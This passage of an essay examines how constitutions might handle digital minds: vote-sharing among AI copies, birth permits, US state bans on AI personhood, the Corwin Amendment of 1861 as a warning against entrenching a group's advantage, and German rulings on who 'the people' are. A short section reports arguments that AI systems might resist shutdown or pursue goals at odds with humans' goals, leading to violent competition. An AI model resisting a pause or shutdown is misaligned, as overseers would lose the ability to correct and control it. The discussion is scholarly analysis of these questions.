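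If one million digital minds each did this in the country of 100 million human voters, there would be a billion digital minds. With one vote each, they would hold 91% of all votes and could pass an amendment that needed three quarters of the vote. With shared votes, they would hold one million votes, just under 1%. The *d* in the threshold formula would count only original minds, so copying would not change it.

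Sharing a vote among copies also eases the problem that *Artificial Persons* raised about minds that split and merge. When two copies merge, their fractions of the vote add up, and nobody has to decide how many persons they were. Officials would only need to track the fractions, as a company keeps a register of its shares.

The rule would still need a provision for deleted copies. If their shares disappeared, a mind that made 999 copies for a day's work would end up with a thousandth of a vote. If their shares passed to the surviving copies, each survivor would gain from each deletion, which is a dangerous incentive.

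Theft is a larger problem, because someone who stole a mind could make 999 copies of it and alter the copies' goals. If the victim and the copies held equal shares of the victim's vote, the copies would control 99.9% of it. A workable rule would therefore give shares only to copies that the voter chose to make.

### Limits on making new minds

Vote-sharing covers copies, but a company that wanted more voters could train a million slightly different minds from scratch. None would be a copy of an existing voter, so they would have no vote to share, and somebody would have to decide how many new digital voters to admit.

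Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would probably restrict births, since otherwise a few irresponsible parents could bankrupt the welfare system. Governments might require parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or issue a limited number of reproductive permits. A bond would protect the welfare budget but not elections, because a rich company could post bonds for as many voters as it wanted. Permits would protect both, although whoever distributed them would have great power over future elections.

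Bostrom and Shulman add that copies made by illegal mass replication might receive less political power than similar minds with a different origin. This would reduce the incentive to make such copies, but the penalty would fall on the copies, who broke no law. Many countries once limited the inheritance rights of children born outside marriage, and most have since concluded that this punished the wrong person. This would be less unfair if illegal copies lost the vote but kept every other protection.

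Any such limit depends on knowing which minds exist. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to monitor privately owned computers, since people could otherwise create, imprison or kill digital minds without anyone knowing. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that examines a machine, reports any crime and forgets everything else. Humans worried about their entitlements would have to accept that inspector in their homes if they owned powerful enough hardware.

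### Would humans accept the same rule?

Shulman and Bostrom have a test for whether such rules discriminate unfairly. If humans would accept a restriction on themselves if they could duplicate at will, it may be acceptable to impose it on digital minds that can. The test follows from the two principles that beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status whether they run on a computer or a brain, and regardless of how they came into existence. But equal status does not require identical treatment, and the ability to multiply overnight is a relevant difference.

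Vote-sharing does well on this test. When a voter freely chooses to make copies, each copy remembers making that choice and knowing it would mean losing most of a vote. That is closer to consent than anything a human child can give to the laws it is born under. A flat ban on votes for minds that run on computers would do worse, because a citizen who became an upload would be unlikely to accept losing the vote for that reason alone.

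The test is easier to pass than it looks, though, because no human can yet duplicate themselves, so humans lose nothing by agreeing to the rule. A rule can also formally apply to everyone but burden one group in practice. Literacy tests in the American South applied to voters of every race, but officials used them to keep Black citizens from voting. Vote-sharing would be easier to defend if it also bound uploaded humans.

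### A digital majority designed to agree

The contented digital supermajority that Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating would uphold the settlement with humans and design later generations to do the same. If amendments required a two-thirds vote, the settlement could survive without the support of most digital minds. In a country with 100 million humans and ten billion digital minds, about 3.3 billion digital voters siding with the humans could block any amendment. Protecting entitlements that rest on ordinary law would take nearly half of the digital minds.

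The difficulty is that the designers would be manufacturing consent. Shulman and Bostrom compare the proposal to shaping a child's preferences. Parents routinely pass on values through teaching and argument, which a child can resist, but many people would object to engineering an embryo to hold its parents' opinions. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences in the digital case. A programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, because there may be no natural default. An engineered human might also have buried inclinations that conflict with the implanted ones, whereas a digital mind could be more unified, or could respect human interests as a small addition to its other concerns.

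These replies answer the charge of cruelty better than the charge of unfairness. A mind might be content with a settlement that gives it too little. Bostrom and Shulman themselves warn about engineered consent, so a vote by such minds would be poor evidence that the human share was just.

The arrangement would also depend on whoever designs the minds. A company that can design minds to be loyal to human pensions can also make them loyal to its own subsidies. Bostrom and Shulman expect that others could later reprogram a digital mind's goals directly, so the arrangement might last only until its supporters' cybersecurity fails.

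### Refusing legal personhood

Hoel and Aguirre would avoid these problems by refusing to grant AIs personhood. Their argument depends on the legal distinction between natural and juristic persons. The state must acknowledge the rights of a natural person, such as a human being, but it chooses which rights to give a juristic person, such as a company. Hoel and Aguirre trace the idea of a juristic person to a commentary of 1250 in which Pope Innocent IV explained how a monastery could hold rights although it had no soul.

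They argue that an AI could qualify as a natural person only if it had a unified conscious experience that lasted over time and included strong pleasures and pains. They think the architecture of current artificial neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. Even if these networks were conscious, they argue, the experience would be of the wrong kind, since frontier systems work more like swarms than like individuals.

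Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, a summary of the paper, shares the worry about copied voters but also warns that company-style personhood could be a shortcut to political power that does not require the vote. American companies already have many of the rights of persons, including the right to spend money to influence elections. If Delaware let an AI run a company, the AI would in effect acquire those rights, and unlike an ordinary company, it could argue eloquently for more.

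Hoel and Aguirre recommend keeping AI systems under the control of natural persons, registering them, and making their decisions readable in court so that nobody can use the systems to avoid liability. They also want developers to build "qualiaphobic" networks, with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If that worked, excluding AI from the vote would wrong nobody, but building such networks would require a better understanding of consciousness than anyone has now.

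The campaign group Move to Amend, which opposes constitutional rights for corporations, reaches a similar conclusion out of concern about corporate power. Its *Statement on Personhood for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls AI an instrument of its corporate owners and says that "all human beings, and human beings only, should have power". It also warns that companies can use constitutional rights to resist regulation even if no court ever declares an AI a person.

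*Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes companies already claiming constitutional protection for their chatbots' output. Character.AI, which makes a companion chatbot, asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a wrongful-death suit, arguing that users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025, the judge did not accept that argument. In 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI told a court in Colorado that its chatbot's outputs were protected speech. A ban on AI personhood does not affect such claims, because the company makes them.

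### The state laws and the Kentucky bill

In 2022, Idaho became the first of the four US states to ban AI personhood. A single section of its code denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects", as Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation* reproduces it. The section does not change existing forms of company, so it might not stop an AI from controlling one. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. According to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, the laws prevent government bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person.

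Tennessee's law, enacted in April 2026, excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines of any type from the state code's definition of "person". FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking service, records votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6. The sponsors raised a related concern about elections, but it was about AI candidates rather than copied voters. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions people in Wyoming and abroad who tried to run AI systems for public office.

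Liability is a more common motive. In September 2026 Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic member of Kentucky's House of Representatives, proposed a law confirming that AI cannot be a person (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*) and that people cannot escape criminal liability just because they used AI to commit a crime (Buczek 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March, and the bill's sponsor told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. As of its latest recorded action, in April, the bill had not become law (Legilist, *HB 3546*).

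The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises these laws for settling an open scientific question. It cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. None of the laws and bills it examined expires or requires a review if the science changes, and it proposes that they lapse after ten years unless the legislature renews them. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights organisation, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was pending in June.

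Some who doubt that AI should have rights now would still leave the question open. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that most legal systems could give AI legal personality, but that none has to and none should for now. Eric Schwitzgebel would prefer that nobody create AI systems whose personhood is debatable, but in *Debatable AI Persons* considers several ways to treat them if they exist. One is to weight their rights by the probability that they are persons. If voting worked this way, a mind with a 10% chance of being a person would get a tenth of a vote, and its owner could make nine copies to bring the total to one vote.

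### Rights with an off-switch

Opponents of AI rights often argue that an AI with legal personhood would have a right to exist, so humans could no longer shut it down if it were dangerous. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) attribute this concern to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari, among others, and argue that it is mistaken.

Their case depends on the difference between deleting a system and pausing it. They assume that an AI recognised as a natural person would have a fundamental right to continue existing. Deletion would violate that right, but a pause that preserves the system's weights (the numbers set by training) and its current state would not, because the same mind can resume later. A pause would restrict only the system's liberty, and the law already restricts human liberty to protect others, for instance through quarantine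 and pretrial detention. Courts generally require the least restrictive measure that achieves the aim. If a pause is enough to keep humans safe, a court could authorise it, provided that the system had a fair procedure and later reviews.

Rights might even make AI systems easier to shut down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* argues that a system has less to lose from a pause, and so less reason to resist it, if the law guarantees that the pause will end. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect human-level AI systems to pursue goals that humans do not share, which would put the two sides in a strategic competition that could turn violent. They propose giving AI systems rights that make peaceful bargaining possible.

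Alexander and Simon present their scheme as a fallback in case a ban on building more advanced AI systems fails. They do not seek rights for current systems, and they would also require an AI person to have moral commitments and the ability to keep promises.

Alexander and Simon argue that safety and AI personhood may be compatible. Their argument is convincing about dangerous machines, since a court may pause an AI that threatens human lives, but it does not solve the problem of elections. A court could hardly pause two hundred million peaceful AI voters for supporting a lower human income, and a government with the power to suspend voters before an election could also choose the winner. Humans would still lose their entitlements if each copy of an AI had a full vote.

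### Why the electorate rule needs entrenchment

If a legislature adopts vote-sharing, permits or bans on personhood as ordinary law, the next legislature can repeal them by simple majority. This is true of the state laws on AI personhood, although *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* criticizes them for closing the question permanently. State laws also give way to federal law, so Congress or the US Supreme Court could override all four.

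Repeal would not require any digital votes. Suppose a party usually loses elections by 52 million human votes to 48 million, but happens to win one. If it expects 90% of digital minds to support it, it could turn its usual defeat into a victory by giving the vote to slightly more than five million of them in its first year in office.

A decision to give AIs the vote would be much harder to reverse than to make, because the AIs would vote in the next election. Alexander and Simon's account of personhood also suggests that reversal would be difficult, since a state may dissolve a company but has no legal discretion to withdraw recognition from a natural person. A simple majority could therefore lift a ban on AI personhood that no later majority could lawfully restore for the minds already recognised.

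Move to Amend wants elected representatives, not judges, to decide what AI is. This arrangement protects humans only as long as humans elect those representatives. The rule on who can vote would be secure only if it were in the constitution, along with the rules on citizenship and personhood that determine who can register. In Germany, the rule would also have to fit the Federal Constitutional Court's definition of "the people".

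Once entrenched, vote-sharing would help prevent its own repeal, because copying would add no votes and a two-thirds requirement for amendments would again be a real obstacle. The constitution could state only the principle that nobody gains votes by making minds, and leave the size of bonds and the format of the register to ordinary law. Humans might still want a separate vote on changes to that principle, since a large human minority could join with digital voters to abolish it.

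### When copies stop being copies

Vote-sharing assumes that officials can recognise a copy. This is easy on the first day, when the files are identical, but Shulman and Bostrom note that even then it may be unclear whether the copy is a new person or the same person running twice. Bostrom and Shulman add that two copies may resemble each other more than a human resembles their own self of decades earlier, and might therefore share some rights and responsibilities.

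After twenty years of different work and friendships, the thousand copies may have little in common except their origin. Counting by descent would still give each of them a thousandth of a vote. This rule is hard to cheat if the records are good, but it becomes less fair as the copies become more different from each other.

Officials could instead give a full vote to any copy that had become different enough. They would need a test of difference, and owners would design copies to pass it. The test would also deny copies full votes for thinking alike, although a million humans who think alike each keep a full vote.

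A quota on full votes might work better. The law could let the number of digital votes grow by 1% a year, roughly as fast as a human population, and give the new votes to the copies that had lived separately for longest. Starting from one million, digital voters would need about 530 years to reach the 200 million needed to outvote 100 million humans by two to one. This quota extends Shulman and Bostrom's idea of birth permits to votes. Many distinct minds would have to wait centuries for a vote, and they might reasonably resent it.

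Descent can be hard to trace as well. Developers already train new models on the outputs of older ones, and this can reproduce much of the older model's behaviour without copying its files. The register would need a rule on whether the new model inherits a share of the older one's vote or counts as new.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* describes a type of mind that would be easier to register. A robot might store its long-term memory and do all its thinking in its own hardware, which no other mind would share, and it could not be backed up. A constitution could reserve full votes for such minds, which officials could count much as they count humans. But a mind like this would die if its body were destroyed, so a digital mind that wanted a full vote would have to give up having a backup.

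## The case against entrenching a group's advantage: the Corwin Amendment of 1861

Humans would both write and benefit from an eternity clause for human income, just as they would with a constitutional rule that made digital minds give up their backups in return for a full vote. The drafters would be judging their own case while those minds had no vote and perhaps did not yet exist. If the drafters were mistaken about what they owed digital minds, an unamendable clause could make the injustice permanent.

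The United States came close to entrenching a group's advantage in 1861, when Congress proposed an amendment meant to protect slavery from every later amendment. The Corwin Amendment is named after Thomas Corwin, the Ohio Republican who steered it through the House of Representatives.

### How Congress passed it

Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in November 1860 on a promise to keep slavery out of the western territories. By February, seven slave states had left the Union and eight more were deciding whether to follow. *Stopping Time* (Bryant 2003) uses the congressional record to trace Congress's search for a concession that might keep those eight in the Union. Republicans rejected a larger package from Senator John J. Crittenden of Kentucky, which would have guaranteed slavery in all territory south of a fixed line and barred its own repeal. Corwin's narrower proposal won over enough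 Republicans to pass.

The Corwin Amendment would have barred any later amendment letting Congress abolish or interfere with a state's "domestic institutions", including that of people "held to labor or service" under the state's laws. Its text does not use the words "slave" or "slavery". David Kilgore, a Republican from Indiana, considered this a merit, and wanted the principle "engraved upon the Mountain rocks, to endure for all time". Another member remarked sarcastically that the phrase "domestic institutions" seemed to protect other, unnamed institutions as well.

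On 27 February the House voted for the amendment by 123 to 71, seven votes short of two thirds. Kilgore got the vote reopened, and the next day the amendment passed by 133 to 65, one vote more than it needed. The Senate debated it into the night before Lincoln's inauguration on 4 March and approved it by 24 to 12, exactly two thirds. According to the National Archives' *Unratified Amendments*, the outgoing president, James Buchanan, signed it, although presidents have no part in amending the constitution.

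All twelve senators who voted against the Corwin Amendment were Republicans. One of them, Lyman Trumbull of Illinois, agreed that Congress had no power over slavery in the states but declared that "no human being shall ever be made a slave by my vote". Southern senators disliked the amendment because it did not mention the territories, which were the subject of their quarrel with Lincoln. James Mason of Virginia compared it to a pill made of bread but voted for it.

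No senator claimed that Congress could abolish slavery in the states under the existing constitution. The amendment was meant to guard against a future majority. Representative Stanton of Ohio explained that the free states would soon make up the three quarters of states needed to amend the constitution, so the South needed protection from "the progress of public opinion in the free States". The amendment would have fixed in advance the position of a group that expected to be outnumbered, and the reason for entrenching human entitlements before digital minds can vote is the same.

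Stanton was counting on secession. With all 15 slave states in the Union, it would have taken 45 free states to make up three quarters of the states, and there were only 19. With seven slave states gone, 24 would be enough.

In his *First Inaugural Address*, Lincoln repeated an earlier assurance that he had neither the intention nor the lawful right to interfere with slavery in the states where it existed. He said he had not seen the amendment but considered its content already implied constitutional law, and added, "I have no objection to its being made express, and irrevocable." On 16 March he sent it to the governors with a letter that neither supported nor opposed it. Lupton's *Abraham Lincoln and the Corwin Amendment* notes that the governors of the seceded states received the same letter.

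### Five ratifications and a war

The amendment needed ratification by 26 of the 34 states. Five ratified it, most of them after the Civil War began in April 1861, and four have since rescinded their ratification.

| State | Ratified | Rescinded |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | April 1861 | No |
| Ohio | May 1861 | 1864 |
| Rhode Island | May 1861 | 2026 |
| Maryland | January 1862 | 2014 |
| Illinois | February 1862 (convention), June 1863 (legislature) | 2022 |

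Some accounts list only Ohio, Maryland and Illinois as having ratified the amendment, and the Illinois convention was not the body that Congress had specified. The National Archives has found no record that Kentucky or Rhode Island sent in their ratifications. But Rhode Island General Assembly's *Solomon seeks to right historic wrong by rescinding Rhode Island's support* (2026) reports that the state's legislature approved the amendment in May 1861, by 43 votes to 18 in the lower house and unanimously in the upper.

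The Corwin Amendment lost its purpose when it failed to stop the war. Four more states seceded, emancipation became a war aim, and in January 1865 Congress proposed an amendment to abolish slavery instead of protecting it. By 6 December, 27 of the 36 states had ratified it, and it became the Thirteenth Amendment.

Congress set no deadline for ratifying the Corwin Amendment, so it never formally expired. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Repealing Rhode Island's Ratification of the Corwin Amendment* (2026) points out that enough states could in theory still ratify it, as they did in 1992 with an amendment proposed in 1789. The Corwin Amendment would now have little effect, since it bars only future amendments and the Thirteenth is already in place.

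### What it would have done if ratified

The Thirteenth Amendment has two sections. One abolishes slavery directly, except as punishment for a crime, and the other lets Congress enforce abolition by law. The Corwin Amendment would plainly have forbidden the enforcement section, because it gives Congress power over slavery within the states. Its wording may not have covered the abolition section, which gives Congress no power. On a literal reading, the states could have adopted that section alone and left the courts to free anyone still held. No court ever had to decide the question, but one that looked at the Corwin Amendment's purpose, as India's Supreme Court might, would probably have held that it forbade both sections.

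Senators disagreed about whether a later amendment could repeal the Corwin Amendment. Stephen Douglas of Illinois held that only a unanimous vote of the states could repeal it, because the new text would be as binding as the rule guaranteeing each state equal suffrage in the Senate. Mason answered that neither was binding, since "the power which makes a Constitution can unmake it". Benjamin Wade of Ohio argued that no legislature can pass a law that its successor cannot repeal, and that the same must hold for those who amend a constitution.

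Friedman, in *Dead Hand Constitutionalism*, assumes that nobody could have altered the Corwin Amendment and treats it as the standard example of a moral choice that no generation should impose on the next. DocsTeach, the National Archives' teaching site, also describes the amendment as making itself unamendable. But its wording did not exempt it from amendment, and Senator George Pugh of Ohio complained at the time that it should have.

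Bryant argues that an ordinary amendment could have repealed the Corwin Amendment had it been ratified. The convention of 1787 broke the amendment rules of the previous constitution, which required every state to agree, and appealed directly to the people. It could therefore limit the amending power it was creating. The Congress of 1861 claimed no such authority. It relied on Article V, the constitution's amendment procedure, which does not grant a power to restrict later amendments, and the founders assumed that a body able to pass a rule could also undo it. Roznai's theory that the amending power may remove whatever it has inserted leads to the same result.

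This is the better view, and it means abolition would have remained possible through the two-step method of repealing the protection first. Other lawful routes would also have stayed open, because the Corwin Amendment limited only amendments. Congress could still have ended slavery in the District of Columbia and the territories, which are not states, as it did in 1862. Lincoln could still have used war powers to issue the Emancipation Proclamation. Each state could have freed the people enslaved under its own laws, as Maryland did in November 1864, less than three years after ratifying the Corwin Amendment.

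All these routes depended on other people's decisions, because enslaved people had no vote. There were also enough slave states to block repeal, with or without the Corwin Amendment. The war removed that obstacle. Eight of the 27 ratifications of the Thirteenth Amendment came from former Confederate states under new governments.

The amendment might have had more force as a promise than as law. Senator James Simmons of Rhode Island predicted that states that had solemnly ratified it would never "deal in bad faith". Even Mason granted it moral authority. Politicians who disliked slavery but wanted to keep their word would have had a respectable reason to leave slavery alone.

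The Corwin Amendment was thus reassuringly weak as entrenchment. A clause that protected itself, in a new constitution and enforced by strong courts, would have prevented repeal. The same features would make a clause for human entitlements more secure, but a drafter cannot make them work only for just interests.

### The argument applied to human privilege

As an argument against entrenching human entitlements, the comparison has five premises:

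1. People who benefit from a privilege are poor judges of whether it is just, especially when those who pay for it cannot vote.
2. Humans would benefit from an entrenched human entitlement, and would adopt it before digital minds could vote.
3. Some digital minds may have a moral status equal to that of humans, or higher.
4. If they do, reserving wealth or power for humans because they are human wrongs those minds.
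5. An unamendable clause removes the ordinary lawful way of correcting the wrong.

Humans should therefore not make their advantage unamendable, however confident they feel. The argument requires only that the drafters cannot rule out that digital minds are conscious.

Two principles that Shulman and Bostrom take from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky support the third premise. Both apply to pairs of beings with the same functionality and conscious experience.

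- **Substrate non-discrimination:** if the two differ only in the material that implements them, such as neurons or computer chips, they have the same moral status.
- **Ontogeny non-discrimination:** if the two differ only in how they came into existence, such as by birth or by copying, they have the same moral status.

Suppose a constitution guarantees an income to a citizen but not to an exact emulation of that citizen's brain. If the emulation has the same experiences as the citizen, the facts that it runs on chips and that a technician made it cannot justify a lower status. Defenders of the clause would need some other reason, such as the emulation's much lower living costs.

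The principles apply only where function and experience are the same, and most digital minds would probably differ from humans in both. Shulman and Bostrom accept that different minds may deserve different treatment, but they warn that the differences could favour digital minds. They call a being with superhuman moral status a "super-patient", and one that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources a "super-beneficiary". If such beings existed, reserving a fixed share of resources for humans would deprive those with the stronger claim.

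Shulman and Bostrom's question about racial supremacy bears on the fourth premise. They urge people to look at the record of similar positions before defending a special privilege for humans. Those positions served to justify the oppression of human groups and the abuse of animals. A defender might reply that everyone may favour their own community, as states already do when they spend more on their own poor than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom answer that this principle would not exclude digital minds who had joined the community as administrators, advisers or personal assistants. People might have closer ties to them than to human strangers on the other side of the world.

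People who favour their own kind can also sincerely wish well to those they harm by doing so. In the Corwin debate, Senator Baker of Oregon hoped that the enslaved would one day be free, but put white people first: "I love their interests and their honor best." A human drafter who wished digital minds well could reason the same way.

The fifth premise is why the objection applies more strongly to eternity clauses than to ordinary constitutional rules. Americans wrote a national ban on alcohol into their constitution in 1919 and repealed it in 1933, although some prominent opponents, including the lawyer Clarence Darrow, had at first thought repeal impossible. Americans could correct the mistake because repeal required only a supermajority, which would not have been enough if an eternity clause had protected the ban.

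Shulman and Bostrom do not conclude that humans should give up every privilege. By their estimate, a split that leaves humans 0.01% of all resources is about 99.99% as good as the best option for someone who wants to maximise total well-being. It may also be more than 90% as desirable for ordinary humans as having everything, because the economy would be so much richer. Both sides therefore have reason to prefer the split before anyone knows which of them will end up in control. Minds that took no part in the bargain would later have to live under it, a problem that Shulman and Bostrom recognise and leave partly open.

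### Where the comparison fails

The Corwin Amendment would have protected a system in which one person owned another and could sell that person's children. A guaranteed minimum income gives its holder a claim on public funds but no authority over anyone. Slavery would have been just as wrong if slaveholders had been poor, because the wrong lies in the control over other people, not in the existence of a protected group. This control is the most important difference between the two cases, although the distinction supports entrenching only those entitlements that give humans no such control.

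Humans might also be the weaker side. Slaveholders had nearly total power over the people they enslaved, whereas a human in a digital economy could be outnumbered, slower and unable to earn a living. But a group's weakness should be judged against the people its protection burdens. Calhoun described slaveholders as a threatened minority, and they were outnumbered by Northern voters, yet they were never weak compared with the people they enslaved. Humans would not be the weaker side either when they adopted the clause, since they would hold all the votes and own all the computers, so their case depends on a forecast that they will become weaker.

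The moral status of digital minds is also in doubt in a way that the humanity of enslaved people never was; even Corwin's euphemism called the enslaved "persons". Digital minds might have no experiences at all, in which case a clause that favoured humans would wrong none of them. But this doubt justifies caution more than permanence. If humans do not know what digital minds are, they have reason to protect themselves for now and equally good reason to keep the question open. People who profit from a low estimate of somebody else's status also tend to be too sure of it. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the US Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens, and Chief Justice Taney wrote as if the matter were beyond doubt.

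Digital minds also differ from enslaved people in that they could copy themselves at will. Equal rights for enslaved people put no unlimited demand on anyone else, but Shulman and Bostrom expect that fast-reproducing digital minds could make "effectively insatiable" claims on public funds. A fixed reserve for humans could therefore be a reasonable response to unlimited reproduction, even for someone who considered every digital mind a full equal. This defence does not justify a reserve that excludes digital minds who accept limits on copying.

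### Tests for a defensible entitlement

These differences suggest three tests, which are inferences from the comparison. None of them settles every case.

A drafter can test whether a clause protects its holders or subjects others to them by asking what it would let a human do to a digital mind. A minimum income would pass. A clause that made all human property unamendable would fail, because some of that property would be computers running conscious minds, and the owner could pause, copy or sell those minds. That would be close to the slavery that the Corwin Amendment protected, and a phrase like "computing equipment" would hide it just as well as "domestic institutions" did. A human veto over cuts to the minimum income would also pass, but a permanent human monopoly on lawmaking would not.

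The line is disputable because somebody has to pay even for a minimum. A libertarian could object that a tax on digital workers makes them labour for humans without their consent. If wages had fallen to the cost of running a machine, the tax might determine how many hours some of them existed. Defenders can reply that human workers already support people who cannot earn a living, and few regard this as servitude. That reply is convincing for a small tax on a rich economy, but less so as the tax takes a larger share.

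**Could those it excludes accept it?** Shulman and Bostrom ask a version of this question, which is whether humans would accept the same rule for themselves. Slavery fails this test because no free person would agree to it, while supporting people who cannot live on the going wage passes easily.

It is hard to decide whose acceptance counts. Actual consent proves little when a designer can engineer it, and defenders of slavery also claimed that the enslaved were content. Hypothetical consent avoids this problem but depends on a theory of how people would choose. A mind that does not know whether it will be one of 100 million humans or one of ten billion digital minds has a 99% chance of being digital. If it wants the best average result, it will care mostly about digital minds. If it wants to avoid the worst result, it will first make sure that nobody starves, and so will accept a minimum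 for humans. On either theory, it would be unlikely to accept a large surplus for humans.

The US constitution once contained an unamendable provision with an expiry date. In 1787 John Rutledge of South Carolina refused to accept an amending power that other states might use against slavery, so the convention barred any amendment before 1808 that affected the clause stopping Congress from banning slave imports. Congress banned them from 1 January 1808, the first day on which it could. Because the protection expired, Congress could correct the wrong without a war or a new constitution, but by then traders had brought in tens of thousands more captives.

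Many defenders of human entitlements would reject this test. If digital minds controlled the review, humans would simply lose their entitlements on the expiry date. If humans alone controlled it, the beneficiaries would again be judging their own case. The legislatures of the 15 slave states could review slavery at any time, and none of them abolished it before the war.

A constitution could ease the conflict by protecting human survival more strongly than human advantage. The best candidate for an unamendable clause is the bare minimum humans need to survive, because people may die if they lose it. If digital minds later prove to be humans' equals, entrenching that minimum will have withheld only a tiny fraction of a very large economy from them. Anything above it, such as Bostrom and Shulman's 10% reserve, could lapse after 20 years unless separate majorities of humans and digital minds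 renewed it. Humans would then have to keep persuading digital minds that the larger share was fair, which slaveholders never had to do with the people they enslaved.

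## Whether entrenched equality and democracy would protect or strike down human entitlements

The moral objection to entrenching a human advantage could become a legal one. Many constitutions make equality, dignity or democracy unamendable, and a clause that reserved income, land or votes for humans might conflict with those principles. If humans added the clause by amendment, digital minds could ask judges to strike it down. If a digital majority later repealed it, humans might ask judges to restore it, but the judges might rule that the unamendable principles had never protected it.

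Humans could appeal to the same principles. Democracy means rule by a people, and humans could argue that "the people" are human and that no amendment may hand the state over to anyone else.

No court is known to have decided whether an unamendable core covers digital minds. The closest evidence comes from cases about groups that a constitution excluded or favoured: foreign residents in Germany, former princes and poorer citizens in India, and minorities in Bosnia. Wherever this section applies these cases to digital minds, it is drawing an inference.

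### Who "the people" are in Germany

Article 20 of Germany's Basic Law says that all state authority comes from "the people", and Article 79(3) bars amendments to that principle. In 1990 the Federal Constitutional Court had to decide who counts as part of "the people".

In February 1989, two German states passed laws that let some foreigners vote in local elections. Schleswig-Holstein let citizens of Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland vote in municipal and county elections after five years' residence. Hamburg let foreigners of every nationality vote for its borough assemblies after eight years. A group of 224 conservative members of the Bundestag challenged the laws, and the Federal Constitutional Court unanimously annulled both on 31 October 1990.

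The judges held that "the people" means German nationals and certain ethnic German refugees whom the constitution treats as nationals. According to *Who are "the people" in the German Constitution?* (Bäumler 2020), they reached this conclusion by reading Article 20 together with Article 116, which defines a German, although the Basic Law does not link the two. They also pointed to other passages that mention "the German people", such as the president's oath of office. Bäumler objects that a constitution which uses "the people" in some articles and "the German people" in others may well mean two different things.

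The court held that state authority comes from a defined group, not from everyone its decisions affect. It therefore rejected the argument, made by supporters of votes for foreigners, that democracy is rule by everyone whom the laws bind. The growth of the foreign population, to more than 7% of West Germany's population and over 20% in some cities, did not change its conclusion. On this reasoning, digital minds that paid German taxes and obeyed German law would have no claim to vote, however many there were. The judges also described the people as a group of human beings bound into a unity, though they had no reason to consider any other kind of voter.

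Scholars who opposed letting foreigners vote had given other reasons, which the court did not rely on. They argued that foreigners can go home if a policy turns out badly, whereas citizens have to live with it and so have more reason to vote responsibly. That argument would favour a digital mind with no other country to go to. They also feared that foreign governments would put pressure on their citizens in Germany. That worry is greater for a digital mind, because its owner might be able to retrain it or switch it off.

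The decision protects humans less than it seems to, because it was mainly about what the existing text allowed. The judges added that Article 79(3) did not rule out a constitutional amendment giving foreigners the vote in local elections, which European governments were then discussing. Parliament passed such an amendment in 1992 for citizens of other member states of the European Community, now the European Union. According to Bäumler, nobody has challenged it before the Federal Constitutional Court. The court has not decided whether an amendment could also open federal elections to foreigners, and some scholars hold that Article 79(3) forbids it. For now, only Germans can vote in federal and state elections, according to the interior ministry (BMI) in *Foreign nationals' right to vote and stand for election*.

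Preuß (2012), in *Rechtsgutachten über die rechtlichen Möglichkeiten der Freien Hansestadt Bremen*, an expert opinion for the parliament of the city-state of Bremen, points out that the group admitted to the local vote in Germany in 1992 grows whenever a country joins the European Union, without any further amendment. It could also grow if an existing member state naturalised digital minds, who would become EU citizens and could vote in any German town that accepted them as residents. EU law sets some limits on naturalisation (in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice stopped Malta from selling its citizenship), but each member state still writes its own nationality law.

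### Widening the people by statute

The court's comments on nationality law matter more for humans than its ban on foreign voters. The judges agreed that, under the democratic ideal, people who live permanently under a state's power should have political rights in it. In a passage Preuß quotes, they held that the place ("der Ort") to achieve this is nationality law, where the legislature can respond to changes in the population.

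According to Pedroza in *The persistence of debates on voting rights for foreign residents in Germany*, this left federal politicians to choose between amending the constitution to redefine the people, which takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and making it easier for foreigners to become German.

Naturalisation is much the easier of the two because nationality law is ordinary law. A simple majority can therefore change who belongs to the people whose authority Germany's constitution puts beyond amendment. A statute in force since 2000 made many children of foreign parents German at birth. In January 2024 the Bundestag cut the usual waiting time for naturalisation from eight years to five, by 382 votes to 234. The votes in favour came from a little over half of all members, far short of the two thirds that a constitutional amendment requires.

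To naturalise digital minds in this way, the Bundestag would have to rewrite the nationality statute, which legislators drafted for humans. The constitution might not prevent this, because the German text of Article 116 defines a German as anyone (*wer*) who holds German nationality, without requiring the holder to be human.

Reversing the decision would be harder than making it. Article 16 of the Basic Law forbids the state to deprive Germans of their nationality, and they cannot lose it against their will if that would leave them stateless. Most digital minds would presumably have no other nationality. A human party that won the next election could stop further naturalisations by statute, but it would need a constitutional amendment to revoke the citizenship of digital minds already naturalised, who would by then be voting.

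Human challengers would have to argue that the unamendable core limits nationality law too. In the 1980s one German scholar argued that the Basic Law imposes an unamendable duty to remain a nation-state with a German cultural identity, and that this duty limits naturalisation. The court did not adopt this theory and instead stressed the legislature's wide discretion.

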